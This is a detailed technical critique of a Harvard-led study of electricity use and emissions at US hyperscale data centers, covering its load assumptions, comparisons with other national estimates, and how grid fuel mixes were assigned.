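Every building has the same u in the estimate, so the choice of scenario changes the states' totals but not their shares. Virginia accounts for about a quarter of the electricity use whether the national total is 68 or 99 TWh. Differences between states in use per building also come entirely from capacity. The average Iowa facility uses 0.27 TWh a year and the average Virginia facility 0.15 TWh because Iowa's facilities have a higher average capacity. The study can't show whether they also use a larger share of that capacity.

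Replacing 0.58 with the team's own regional values for u would change the state totals only slightly. Oregon's total would fall from 11 to about 10.2 TWh at 0.54, and Texas's would rise from 4.6 to about 5.1 TWh at 0.64.

In Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026), Clayton Aldern of the environmental news site Grist compared how much electricity the study's facilities used with each state's retail electricity sales in 2024. The facilities used the equivalent of 18.6% of the electricity sold in Oregon, 15.5% in Virginia and 13.1% in Iowa, compared with about 2% nationally.

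### Testing the estimate against utility figures

The obvious way to test u is to divide the metered electricity use of some of the 403 facilities by their capacity. Guidi and colleagues report no such test, although they may be the only people outside the industry who could do it, since the capacities are confidential. Meta, for example, has published the yearly electricity use of its individual data center sites, and the team has Baxtel's capacities for them. The team had good reason not to base its estimate on company reports, but it could have used them to check a few sites.

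There is also no official national total to compare the estimate with. Federal surveys of electricity sales generally sort customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, with no separate class for data centers, according to Fortune. The only figures available for comparison are partial ones from two states.

The consultancy ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia estimated that data centers of all kinds used about 23% of Oregon's electricity in 2025, up from about 3% in 2015. *Oregon data centers by the numbers* (Buckley, 2026) reports 111 facilities in the state. The Harvard-led study includes 56, about half as many, and in its central scenario they account for 18.6% of the state's electricity sales. The 23% and 18.6% estimates are consistent if the facilities missing from the study are mostly small.

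The Oregon figure is more useful as an upper limit. If 11 TWh is 18.6% of sales, the state's total sales were about 59 TWh, and a 23% share for data centers is 13.6 TWh. But the study period was centered earlier, on November 2024, and that share was still growing. At two percentage points a year, the average rate over the decade, the share would have been nearer 21.7% then, or 12.8 TWh. In the study's highest scenario, its 56 facilities use 13.3 TWh, more than all the data centers in the state would have used. In the 0.663 scenario they use 12.6 TWh, which leaves only about 0.2 TWh for the state's other data centers.

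So in Oregon, either u was well below 0.70 or Baxtel's capacities are too high. The central scenario leaves a reasonable amount for the other facilities, nearly 2 TWh. The test is rough because the 23% comes from an analysis and not directly from meters, and because recent growth may not have matched the ten-year average. Faster growth would lower the ceiling further. Oregon's cool climate also keeps cooling loads down, which favors a low u, so the result doesn't rule out 0.70 in Texas.

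Dominion Energy, the largest seller of electricity in Virginia, estimated that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. Fortune contrasts this with the study's figure of 15% and concludes that the study likely underestimates electricity use.

The 28% is a share of Dominion's sales, while the 15.5% is a share of all electricity sold in Virginia. If Dominion sells two-thirds of the state's electricity, 28% of its sales is about 19% of the state total, or 25 TWh, which is only 4 TWh more than the central scenario.

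If Dominion sells more than 55% of Virginia's electricity, as it very likely does, its data center customers alone use more than the study's 21 TWh. The total for all data centers in the state must be higher still, because other suppliers, including electric cooperatives, also serve data centers in Northern Virginia.

Part of the gap exists because Dominion's figure is for the whole of 2025, while the study ended in April of that year. Guidi warned, in comments that Edwards quotes, that new buildings and expanded campuses could already have made the total "substantially larger" by 2026. Dominion's figure also includes data centers too small for the study.

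The rest of the gap could come from missing hyperscale facilities or from a u that is too low, and the Virginia numbers aren't enough to tell which. At a u of 0.70, the study's 142 facilities would use 25 TWh, which would account for the whole gap if Dominion's share is two-thirds. Fortune attributes the gap to the study covering only hyperscale facilities the team could verify. That explanation seems better, because 272 of Baxtel's 675 records are missing from the study, and a u of 0.70 gives too much electricity in Oregon.

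### How far the range can be trusted

The range of 68 to 99 TWh comes from four plausible scenarios for turning capacity into average demand. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so the range isn't a confidence interval, and fairly ordinary circumstances could put the true figure outside it. Guidi and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that the scenarios "together bracket the uncertainty" in this conversion.

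Empty space is one of them. If a fifth of the 16,080 MW was in halls that had no equipment yet, the average u would fall to about 0.46 and the total to 65 TWh, below the bottom of the range. This is plausible because hyperscale companies were building quickly in 2024, and they often fill a new building in stages.

If Baxtel's megawatts covered only the computers, the estimate would instead be too low. The cross-check would not need to divide by 1.30, so the coefficient would be 0.59 × 1.29, or 0.76, and the same 403 facilities would use about 107 TWh.

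## How the total compares with other estimates, and how much of it is AI

The 82 TWh can also be compared with other national estimates. The Harvard-led team started from a list of buildings, while other researchers start from the number of servers manufacturers ship, or from the capacity developers have announced or asked utilities to supply.

### Buildings, servers and plans

A list of buildings shows where data centers use electricity, so researchers can match each building with a grid. The method misses any building that isn't on the list, and researchers have to assume how much power the equipment in the listed buildings draws.

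Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the number of servers in use, estimated from yearly shipments and an assumed server lifespan. It multiplies the number of each type of server by that type's average power, adds storage and networking equipment, and multiplies the sum by PUE to include cooling and losses. For 2024 it estimates 30.9 million servers and total use of 192 TWh, or 4.7% of US electricity. Like the Harvard-led estimate, it excludes cryptocurrency mining.

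The result depends heavily on the assumed average power. For example, an AI server rated at 10 kW that draws 8 kW when working and 2 kW when idle averages 3.2 kW if it works 20% of the time. If it works 30% of the time and draws 3 kW when idle, it averages 4.5 kW, about 40% more. When Smith and colleagues tested a similar change for 2030 in servers that answer users' requests, their total for all data centers rose by a fifth. Measurements support the lower idle figure, but some industry experts told the researchers that idle servers in commercial use could draw half their rated power.

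Shipment data are also imprecise about where servers end up. The laboratory's data supplier counts all the world's custom AI chips as being in the United States, although some of the custom chips Google rents out are in Taiwan and the Netherlands. The supplier also later cut its 2023 and 2024 counts of graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips, which slightly lowered the laboratory's estimates for past years.

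Announced projects give much larger totals. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) uses a commercial list of 5,105 existing and planned campuses, about half of which have a known capacity. For data centers already operating, it uses the same formula as the Harvard-led team but with a load factor of 0.67, and estimates 230 TWh for 2025. A load factor of 0.58 would have given 199 TWh.

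For 2030, the Harvard-led team adds every project that developers have announced, which raises the total to 2,086 TWh, about half of current US electricity use. The team calls this an outer bound because many of the projects may never open. Smith and colleagues expect 521 to 843 TWh in 2030.

*Powering Intelligence 2026*, by EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, also draws on announced projects but uses them to build low, medium and high scenarios. It projects that data centers will use 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030, close to the Berkeley laboratory's 9.5 to 15.3%. Announced projects can therefore be the basis of a sensible forecast, but only after forecasters guess how many will be built.

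The capacity requested for grid connections needs a similar downward adjustment. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centers often start with a bigger connection than they need. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use around half of their connection's capacity on average, but say the evidence for this is thin.

### The totals side by side

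Guidi and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that all US data centers used about 200 TWh in 2024, of which hyperscale data centers used about 120 TWh. The Berkeley laboratory's estimate of the total is close, at 192 TWh, but both organizations rely on data on server shipments, so their estimates could share the same errors.

Estimates for 2025 vary more. Smith and colleagues expect growth of 22% over 2024, which gives about 234 TWh. This is partly a projection, because their shipment data cover only the first three quarters of the year. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues cite Muller's estimate of 250 TWh. McCarthy (2026) reports a much higher estimate of nearly 313 TWh from the Energy Institute, a professional body for people who work in energy.

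The Energy Institute also says that the United States accounted for nearly 40% of the world's data center demand, which implies a world total of about 780 TWh. The IEA's world total is much lower, at 485 TWh. The institute may be counting things that the others leave out, such as bitcoin mines.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard-led study | May 2024 to April 2025 | 403 US hyperscale data centers | 82 TWh (68 to 99) |
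| IEA, as cited by Guidi and colleagues | 2024 | US hyperscale data centers | About 120 TWh |
| IEA, as cited by Guidi and colleagues | 2024 | All US data centers | About 200 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues | 2024 | All US data centers | 192 TWh |
| Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues | 2025 | All US data centers | 230 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues | 2025 | All US data centers | About 234 TWh, partly projected |
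| Muller | 2025 | All US data centers | 250 TWh |
| Energy Institute, as reported by McCarthy | 2025 | All US data centers | Nearly 313 TWh |

The 403 data centers' 82 TWh is 43% of the Berkeley total for 2024. But the midpoint of the study period is four months after the midpoint of 2024. At 22% annual growth, the national total would have risen to about 205 TWh by then, which makes the share about 40%.

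### How much of hyperscale use the 403 cover

Guidi and colleagues use the IEA figures to estimate how much of the country's hyperscale electricity use their list covers. They attribute 60% of 200 TWh, or 120 TWh, to hyperscale data centers. In the central scenario, the data centers on their list use 82 TWh, which is 68% of that amount. The share is 56% in the lowest scenario and 82% in the highest.

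The 200 TWh figure seems to be rounded up. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projects that US data center use will rise by about 240 TWh, or 130%, between 2024 and 2030, which implies about 185 TWh in 2024. NS Energy reports that the agency put world use at 415 TWh in 2024 and the US share at 45%, or about 187 TWh. The report's text on the website REGlobal gives around 180 TWh.

With a total of 185 TWh, the hyperscale part would be 111 TWh. That figure is for calendar 2024, and four more months of growth at the Berkeley laboratory's rate would raise it to about 119 TWh. The two corrections nearly cancel, so the 68% figure barely changes, more or less by luck.

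The 60% is harder to check, and it may not describe the same group of buildings. The IEA counts colocation separately from hyperscale, while the Harvard-led team includes colocation buildings that serve hyperscale companies. If a tenth of the 82 TWh came from buildings that the IEA classes as colocation, the list would cover only about 62% of the IEA's hyperscale total. In the central scenario, coverage can't be estimated much more precisely than 55 to 75%.

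Guidi and colleagues say the comparison suggests that their data are "broadly consistent in scale" with the IEA's, but almost any result would have been consistent. If they had found 40 TWh, they could have concluded that their list covered a third of the total. Only a figure above 120 TWh would have shown that something was wrong.

The 272 records that the team dropped could account for most of the missing 38 TWh. They would add about 36 TWh if all of them were operating and resembled the six facilities with estimated capacities.

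IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* reports that data centers of all kinds use 25% of Virginia's electricity. The study's 142 facilities there use the equivalent of 15.5%, which by this rough comparison is about three-fifths of the data center total. That share is well above the 40% nationally, as expected in a state where hyperscale companies dominate.

### Three to four times the 2018 figure

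The last peer-reviewed estimate for US hyperscale data centers covered 2018. In *The environmental footprint of data centers in the United States* (2021), Siddik, Shehabi and Marston estimated that these data centers used 22.85 TWh of electricity and were responsible for 10.5 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions. The Harvard-led study's central estimate for electricity use is 3.6 times as high, with a range of 3.0 to 4.3 times.

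Emissions rose less than electricity use. The published total of 25.7 million metric tons is 2.4 times the 2018 figure, but emissions per kilowatt-hour fell from about 460 grams in 2018 to 313. The June preprint had shown them rising to 545 grams, so the journal revision changed the direction of this trend as well as the size of the total.

Much of the increase in electricity use must be real. Smith and colleagues report that earlier estimates for all US data centers were roughly 60 to 80 TWh around 2017, so their 192 TWh for 2024 is 2.4 to 3.2 times as high. Hyperscale use should have grown faster, because companies were moving work out of their own data centers. According to Guidi and colleagues, the share of server electricity used by these internal centers fell from more than 60% in 2014 to just under 10% by 2023.

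It is unclear how much of the difference between the two estimates is real, because the studies used different lists of data centers and different methods. Siddik and colleagues estimated electricity use from floor space, while the Harvard-led team used capacity and an assumed load.

Differences between the two lists of data centers could affect the comparison more than differences in method. If the 2018 list was complete and the new one covers 68% of hyperscale use, then use grew from 22.85 to 120 TWh, or by a factor of 5.3. If the 2018 list covered only half of hyperscale use, then use grew from about 46 to 120 TWh, or by a factor of 2.6. The definitions of hyperscale may also differ. If the 2018 study counted leased buildings as colocation, some of the growth is reclassification. Applying one method to both lists would show how much the change of method contributed.

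Guidi and colleagues attribute the increase to hyperscale data centers displacing smaller, less efficient ones, and don't discuss these other possibilities. Elsewhere they say the 2018 figures are outdated partly because of Bitcoin mining, but mining can't explain the gap because their total excludes it.

### Why the study can't separate AI

The study's inputs don't distinguish AI from other computing. A 30 MW building gets the same estimate, 0.15 TWh a year, whether it is full of ordinary web servers or AI chips. Operators don't disclose the mix, and many buildings contain both.

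Power per square meter doesn't reliably indicate how much of a facility's electricity use is AI. AI equipment packs more power into less space, but an entry that pairs a whole campus's power with one building's floor area would also look unusually dense, as Wyoming's two facilities do.

Even an operator with perfect records would have to decide what counts as AI. Meta designed its own AI chips largely to rank posts and ads, which is very different from what most people mean by the AI boom. Some AI programs also run on ordinary processors, and Smith and colleagues put servers with those processors in a separate category.

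Like TIME's headline, other coverage left all this out. Udinmwen (2026), in *So much for green AI*, presented the results as the fossil fuel reality behind the "US AI boom", and the article's summary said coal was supplying "15% of the surge". The study didn't measure a surge, and the 15% is coal's share of all the electricity the data centers used in a year, for every purpose. Euronews' *Europe’s data centre boom comes with a Denmark-sized carbon warning* (2026) has "the dark side of AI" in its web address.

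The title of Dominici's own article, which refers to "the Data Centers Powering AI", may have encouraged them. These data centers do power AI, but they also store photos, stream video and run company payrolls.

### What other work says about AI's share

Server counts give a rough idea of how much of the electricity went to AI. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers had 4.2 million servers with GPUs or other specialized AI chips in 2024. These accelerated servers made up about 14% of all servers, but each uses far more power than an ordinary server. Those with custom chips drew about 950 watts on average.

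If all 4.2 million averaged 1 kW, they used 37 TWh in the year, or 42 TWh with cooling and losses, which is 22% of the 192 TWh. If they averaged 1.5 kW, because servers with eight GPUs draw more, they used 63 TWh with cooling and losses, or 33%.

Hyperscale data centers probably have more than their share of these machines. If they had all the machines, AI would account for 35 to 53% of the IEA's 120 TWh. If AI were spread evenly across all data centers, the share would be 22 to 33%. So AI probably used between a fifth and a half of the study's 82 TWh, or roughly 18 to 43 TWh. This is a crude estimate, and it leaves out AI that runs on ordinary processors.

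The size of the buildings also suggests that most were not built mainly for AI. The IEA says an AI-focused hyperscale data center can have a capacity of 100 MW or more, while a conventional data center has around 10 to 25 MW. The median in the study is 36 MW.

The headlines may become accurate in a few years. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of all US data center electricity in 2030, not counting the power needed to cool them.

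Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*, estimated AI's emissions separately. They used a forecast of AI chip production, which limits how many AI servers can be installed, to estimate how many the United States would install from 2024 to 2030 and how much power those servers would need. They distributed the servers among the states in the same pattern as AI companies' existing large data centers, added cooling based on each state's climate, and applied a forecast of how clean each region's grid would be.

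| Scenario | Electricity, yearly average | Emissions, yearly average (CO2-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 147 TWh | 24 million metric tons |
| Middle | 174 TWh | 27 million metric tons |
| Highest | 245 TWh | 44 million metric tons |

The figures from Xiao and colleagues are averages over seven years, mostly in the future, and AI used far less electricity in 2024 than the average. Even their lowest electricity figure is higher than the 82 TWh that the 403 data centers used for everything. Comparing their 24 million with the study's 25.7 million therefore doesn't show that AI causes nearly all of the emissions.

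Their emissions are also low for the amount of electricity, at roughly 155 to 180 grams per kilowatt-hour, because they use a forecast of a much cleaner grid. The forecast includes the effects of the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidized clean power. Congress cut back the law's wind and solar credits in 2025, so the emissions range may be too low.

The range has often been misreported. Marshall (2025), in *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom*, attributes the 24 to 44 million tons to all US data centers, but it covers only AI servers and their cooling. According to The Next Web's *How many cars’ worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?*, one widely shared headline equated the emissions with those of 24 million cars. The headline's writer probably mistook tons for cars, since Marshall's article equates the range with the emissions of 5 to 10 million cars.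 Guidi and colleagues write that AI servers could generate 24 to 44 million tons "between 2024 and 2030", which reads like a total for the whole period, but the range is annual. The total for the period would be about 170 to 310 million tons.

### Growth since April 2025

Total US electricity use has kept rising since the study period ended, but federal statistics can't show how much data centers have grown. Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* reports EIA's total for 2025 as 4,195 TWh, the second record in a row, with forecasts of 4,248 TWh for 2026 and 4,379 TWh for 2027. EIA says commercial customers, which include data centers, account for most of the growth.

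The Berkeley laboratory's model is still the best evidence on data centers alone. Smith and colleagues forecast that, after the 22% rise in 2025, the total will rise a further 29% in 2026, to about 302 TWh.

The 2026 forecast is hard to reconcile with EIA's. It has data centers alone using 68 TWh more electricity, while EIA expects the whole country's use to rise by only 53 TWh. Both can be right only if everyone else uses less, but EIA says homes and other businesses are using more. Either the forecast's 29% figure is too high or EIA has underestimated demand.

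Worldwide growth was slower. The IEA found that data centers used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, although AI-focused sites used 50% more.

Some of the fastest growth is in states that already matter most in the study. S&P Global (2026) forecast that data centers' demand for grid power would grow in 2026 by more than 50% in both Ohio and Iowa, and by 36% in Texas, to 13.5 gigawatts. The Texas figure probably isn't average use, because drawing 13.5 gigawatts all year would use 118 TWh, nearly 40% of the Berkeley laboratory's forecast for the whole country.

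Guidi's warning that the total could already be much larger is therefore reasonable. The middle of 2026 is 20 months after the middle of the study period. If hyperscale use grew at the worldwide rate of 17% a year over that time, it would have risen from 82 TWh to about 107 TWh, or to about 121 TWh at the Berkeley laboratory's rates. These figures include new buildings as well as growth at the original 403, and they may be too low, because hyperscale data centers have probably grown faster than other data centers.

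## Which power plants are assigned to a data center

To estimate CO2 emissions from electricity use, Guidi and colleagues had to decide which power plants supply each data center. If a plant makes 10% of the electricity in a balancing authority's territory, for example, they assume it supplies 10% of the electricity used by each data center there.

The plant data come from eGRID, a database in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists the yearly generation, fuel and emissions of nearly every plant connected to the grid. WattTime, a nonprofit that tracks emissions from electricity, supplied the map of balancing authorities. The team placed each data center and each plant on this map and applied two formulas:

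plant's share = plant's net generation in a year ÷ net generation of all plants in the balancing authority

electricity assigned to the plant = plant's share × data center's electricity use in a year

Net generation is the electricity a plant sends to the grid, after subtracting what the plant itself uses. For example, suppose a balancing authority has only three plants and a data center there uses 0.2 TWh a year:

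| Plant | Net generation | Share | Electricity assigned to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 6 TWh | 60% | 0.12 TWh |
| Nuclear | 3 TWh | 30% | 0.06 TWh |
| Wind | 1 TWh | 10% | 0.02 TWh |

A second data center that used 0.4 TWh would get twice as much from each plant. The team estimates CO2 by multiplying the electricity from each plant by that plant's emissions per kilowatt-hour.

The shares add up to 100%, so if every customer used this rule, each plant's output would be counted exactly once. No customer could claim only the wind farm's output and leave the gas plant's to other customers. The rule also makes no adjustment for clean power that an operator has bought by contract.

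The study links each data center to every power plant in its balancing authority, and the 403 data centers to 4,819 plants in all. Each data center therefore gets the average fuel mix of its territory, so the preprint's statement that the team "pinpointed the power plants" supplying each one overstates the method's precision. eGRID has a separate sheet with one row for each balancing authority, and the team could have taken much the same fuel mix from it without going through the plants.

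The study assigns each data center a blend of electricity sources, and the 54% is the fossil share of all the data centers' electricity combined. National Geographic writes that most of the data centers "are powered by fossil fuels", but the study doesn't classify individual data centers as fossil-fueled or clean.

### A somewhat cleaner mix than the country's

The June preprint's fuel shares use 2023 eGRID data, so the fair comparison is with the 2023 national mix in EPA's *eGRID Summary Tables 2023* (2025).

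| Source of electricity | All 403 data centers | Data centers in PJM | All US generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 38.2% | 45.5% | 43.2% |
| Coal | 15.2% | 13.8% | 16.1% |
| Oil and other fossil fuels | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| **All fossil fuels** | **53.9%** | **60.0%** | **60.3%** |
| Nuclear | 20.9% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Renewables | 25.3% | 6.8% | 21.1% |

By this measure, 54% of the data centers' electricity came from fossil fuels. Dominici writes that this share surprised the team, but it is lower than the 60% in the average US mix.

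PJM accounts for 37.5 of the 82 TWh (46%), and its fossil share is almost the same as the nation's, so the difference comes from the data centers outside PJM. Their electricity works out to about 49% fossil and 41% renewable, partly because of dams in the Northwest and wind farms on the Plains.

The preprint nevertheless says that about 90% of the data centers' electricity use is in balancing authorities with a carbon intensity above the national average. Dominici, describing the published version, puts the share at about a quarter. The fuel shares are the same in both versions, so the team must have corrected how it converted the fuel mix into emissions.

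The February draft by Guidi and colleagues had a higher fossil share, at almost 60%. Its carbon intensity of about 561 grams per kilowatt-hour nearly matches the 562 grams that the preprint reports using 2022 plant data, so the draft evidently used the 2022 edition of eGRID. But one year of change on the grid seems too little to explain a drop of five or six percentage points in the fossil share. The preprint states that its shares "are not plant-count shares", so perhaps the earlier figure came from counting plants of each type instead of adding up their generation.

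### Where to draw the boundary

The rule depends on which plants count as being on the same grid. The team used balancing authorities, but EPA's *Frequent Questions About eGRID* recommends using the average for the eGRID subregion to estimate emissions from electricity use. EPA drew these subregions to follow the physical limits of the grid and so that little electricity flows between them. It notes that balancing authorities can be very small.

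PJM has the opposite problem, because it is so large that it covers several EPA subregions with quite different plants. The team gives data centers in Virginia and Ohio the same fossil share, 60.0%, although they fall in different subregions. The shares below come from EPA's 2023 tables.

| State | Fossil share of the state's own plants | Fossil share of its main EPA subregion |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 57.8% | 50.1% |
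| Ohio | 84.1% | 63.8% |
| Iowa | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Oregon | 37.9% | 41.7% |

If the study had used EPA's subregions, the fossil-fuel share of the electricity assigned to Virginia's data centers would be ten percentage points lower, mostly because the Virginia and Carolina subregion gets 40% of its electricity from nuclear plants. Ohio's share would be about four points higher.

The choice of which power plants to assign hardly affects the national result, because the errors in individual states largely cancel out. The preprint lists electricity use for the ten states with the highest emissions, which together have 80% of the total. If each of those states is given the electricity mix of its main subregion, their average fossil share is about 53%, almost the same as the study's 53.9%.

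Wind turbines generated 59.3% of the electricity produced in Iowa in 2023, and some of the state's data centers buy power from a utility that owns many of those turbines. But most of Iowa belongs to MISO, a balancing authority that extends from Minnesota to Louisiana. The team's rule assigns an Iowa data center, even one surrounded by wind farms, a share of all the power generated in MISO, including coal power from Indiana and gas power from Louisiana. Indiana and Louisiana each generate more than 80% of their electricity from fossil fuels.

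The case for using MISO's mix is that MISO runs its plants as one system, and a utility that owns a wind farm sells the output into the shared market. If Iowa's data centers counted Iowa's wind as theirs, customers in Indiana would have to count less of it. But MISO's mix ignores the limits of its power lines. On a windy night, Iowa may have more wind power than the lines can carry south, and then local customers use more of it than customers in Louisiana do.

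EPA's subregion for the upper Midwest, where electricity is 37.6% wind and 35.2% coal, is a reasonable compromise. For an average Iowa data center, which uses 0.27 TWh a year, using the subregion's mix instead of the state's lowers the assigned wind power from 0.16 to 0.10 TWh.

The mix of power plants assigned to an Oregon data center near a federal dam depends on which balancing authority's territory it is in. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells the output of the dams on the Columbia River, runs one balancing authority, and the utility PacifiCorp runs another next to it. The study's data centers in these two territories use similar amounts of electricity (6.2 TWh in Bonneville's and 6.5 TWh in PacifiCorp's western territory). Two identical data centers a few miles apart could be assigned very different mixes, even if the same high-voltage lines served both.

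Being close to the dam makes no difference under the rule. That seems right, because the dam was supplying other customers before the data center arrived. Assigning the hydropower first to the nearest building would make other customers' electricity dirtier on paper.

EPA's Northwest subregion avoids the boundary between Bonneville and PacifiCorp, but coal makes up 16.4% of its generation. An Oregon data center would therefore be counted as getting about a sixth of its electricity from coal, although Oregon's own plants burned none in 2023.

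### Electricity from the next grid over

The rule counts the electricity that plants in a territory generate, which isn't always what customers there use. The regional figures leave out imports and exports, according to EPA's *Technical Guide for eGRID2023* (2025).

Suppose the dams in one territory generate 6 TWh a year, and the territory buys another 4 TWh from coal plants in a neighboring territory. Coal supplies 40% of the electricity the first territory's customers use, but the rule assigns a data center there 100% hydropower. It assigns all of the coal power, including the 4 TWh that was sold, to the neighboring territory's customers.

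Territories with a lot of hydropower are especially prone to this error. Rainfall limits how much their dams can generate in a year, so they often trade with their neighbors to balance supply and demand, according to WattTime's *Why hydro-dominated grids can have surprisingly high marginal emissions rates*. The Oregon figures are therefore less certain than those for PJM.

Electricity trade is less of a problem with a large territory, because more of it happens inside the boundary. Virginia's plants generated 91 TWh in 2023. The study equates 21 TWh with 15.5% of the state's electricity sales, which implies that Virginia uses about 135 TWh a year, so about a third of its electricity must come from other states. Using only the state's own plants would leave out those imports. PJM's mix includes most of them, which is the best argument for the team's choice of boundary, at least in Virginia.

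California also imports a lot of electricity. Its plants generated 216 TWh in 2023, and it consumed about 251 TWh by the preprint's estimate. But data centers in California's main balancing authority account for only 0.6 TWh of the electricity use in the study, so the error there barely affects the national result.

The formula also leaves out electricity lost on the way to the data center. EPA estimates that US power lines and transformers lose about 4.2% of the electricity that plants generate. At that rate, plants would have to generate nearly 86 TWh to deliver 82 TWh. This doesn't change the fuel shares, but the emissions estimate could be up to 4% too low. The error is probably smaller, because many large data centers connect directly to high-voltage lines, which lose less than the wires to a house.

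### Data centers with their own gas turbines

Some developers install gas turbines on site because they can't get a large enough grid connection quickly. eGRID may miss these turbines because it covers plants that supply the grid and report to the federal government. If it does, the rule treats the data center as if all its electricity came from the grid.

A well-known example is Colossus, a data center in Memphis where Elon Musk's company xAI trains AI models. In July 2025, the Shelby County Health Department gave xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW. Running at an average of 58% of capacity, the load the study assumes for data centers, they would generate about 1.25 TWh a year.

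Memphis is in the territory of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), where the preprint's mix is 47.6% fossil, 41.7% nuclear and 10.7% renewable. The rule would therefore count more than half of those 1.25 TWh as carbon-free, although they all came from burning gas. That error is large for TVA, where the study's data centers use only 2.9 TWh in total, but correcting it would raise the national fossil share by less than one percentage point.

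It is unclear how much of this affects the published figures. The list of 403 data centers is confidential, and the permit came after the study period ended. The problem will grow if more developers build their own plants.

Adding the turbines to eGRID wouldn't solve the problem either. The rule would spread their 1.25 TWh over every customer in TVA's territory, where it would make up well under 1% of the mix, and the data center next to the turbines would still be assigned 42% nuclear power.

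Guidi and colleagues say that eGRID misses small solar installations, which could make some regions look dirtier than they are. They don't mention on-site gas generators, and leaving those out has the opposite effect.

The preprint is also unclear about which small plants it leaves out. It says generators under 25 MW are missing because EPA has no plant-level factors for them, but EPA's eGRID database covers plants from 1 MW upward. 25 MW is roughly the size at which plants must report monitored emissions to EPA. For smaller plants, EPA estimates emissions from the fuel they burn. If the team dropped everything under 25 MW, it left out many solar farms that are in eGRID.

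The preprint cites the output of solar installations under 1 MW, about 2% of US generation, as evidence that leaving out plants under 25 MW omits little. That figure doesn't include plants between 1 and 25 MW, so the fossil share could be slightly too high.

### Plant data from 2023 for electricity used in 2024–25

The plant data are for calendar year 2023. The preprint describes this as a one-year lag behind the study period, but the midpoints of the two periods are 16 months apart.

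The team had no eGRID edition newer than 2023 to use. EPA's *Detailed Data* (2025), the eGRID download page, listed the 2024 edition for release in January 2026, but still offered only 2023 data after an update in May 2026. EPA advises using the most recent edition available in this situation, so the team's choice was sound.

Open Grid Emissions, an open-source project that combines federal data on power plants, now has data for 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Open Grid Emissions Initiative*. This alternative may have come too late for the study, but someone could use it to redo the calculation.

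National figures suggest that newer data would change the fossil share only slightly. EEI's *Industry Data*, from the trade association of investor-owned electric companies, gives 42.5% gas and 14.9% coal for 2024. The total of about 57% is two points lower than for the same fuels in eGRID's 2023 data. Part of the drop may not be real, because EEI's 6.9% solar share seems to include rooftop panels, which eGRID leaves out. For 2025, EIA reports 58% fossil, with coal back up to 17%. If the data centers' regions followed the national trend, their fossil share in the study period was perhaps 52 or 53%.

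Guidi and colleagues repeated the calculation with 2022 plant data to test how the data year affected the results. In the preprint's central scenario, estimated emissions rose 3%, from 44.6 to 46.0 million metric tons. The researchers attribute the difference to updated data on the plants' generation, emissions rates and fuel mix.

The 3% increase in emissions looks suspiciously low given the regional results. With the 2022 data, carbon intensity was 10% higher in PJM, 8% higher in MISO and 9% higher in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Plains. The data centers use about 65% of their electricity in these three regions, so emissions there should have risen by 2.9 million tons, twice the reported total increase of 1.4 million. Emissions in all the other regions combined would have to be about 11% lower with the 2022 data to offset the rest. More rain in the Northwest in 2022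 could explain some of that, but 11% is a large difference.

EPA's national average for power plants fell 7%, from 823.1 pounds of CO2 per megawatt-hour in 2022, according to its *eGRID2022 Summary Tables* (2024), to 767.2 pounds in 2023. A one-year difference can therefore change emissions by several percent, even when the fossil share hardly moves, because gas plants emit much less than coal plants.

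The test also goes back a year, from 2023 to 2022, while the study's gap is between 2023 and 2024–25. It shows roughly how much a one-year difference can change the result, but not whether the published total is too high or too low.

### Yearly averages for hourly use

A data center runs day and night, while the mix of power plants on the grid changes by the hour. The team uses one average mix for the whole year, which can be wrong even for a data center whose power draw never changes.

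Suppose a grid uses 150 MWh of electricity in a typical daytime hour, including 60 MWh from solar farms, and 100 MWh in a typical night hour, all from gas. If day and night are equally long, solar supplies 60 of every 250 MWh, or 24%, and the team's rule assigns a data center that share. But a data center with a constant load gets 40% of its electricity from solar during the day and none at night, which averages 20%. The yearly average overstates its solar share because the other customers use more of their electricity during the day.

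On a windy grid, the yearly average can understate how much of a data center's electricity comes from wind. This happens if the wind blows hardest at night, when other customers use little electricity but the data center uses as much as it does during the day.

Guidi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with cooling. Chillers work hardest on hot afternoons, when solar power may be plentiful or grid operators may be starting up their least efficient gas plants. They say this effect could raise or lower emissions, depending on the region.

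Fixing this would take hourly data on both the power plants and the data centers. The plant data are improving. *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that Congress has told EIA to publish hourly emissions rates for each balancing authority, although such reporting is still at an early stage (Resources' *Improving Public Data on the Carbon Intensity of the US Electric Grid*). Hourly loads for individual data centers are harder to get, because operators rarely publish even their yearly electricity use.

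## Carbon intensity and why the emissions total fell

The Harvard-led team's estimate of CO2 emissions from the 403 data centers fell by half during 2026. It was more than 52 million tons in February, 44.6 million in June and 25.7 million in the published study. Most of the fall came from a lower carbon intensity, and the rest from a lower electricity estimate. The earlier intensities were almost certainly wrong, and so was the team's conclusion that data centers run on unusually dirty electricity.

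| Version | Data centers | Electricity | CO2 (million metric tons) | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Against the US average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 preprint | 2,132 of all kinds | 192.6 TWh | 105.6 | 548 | 48% above |
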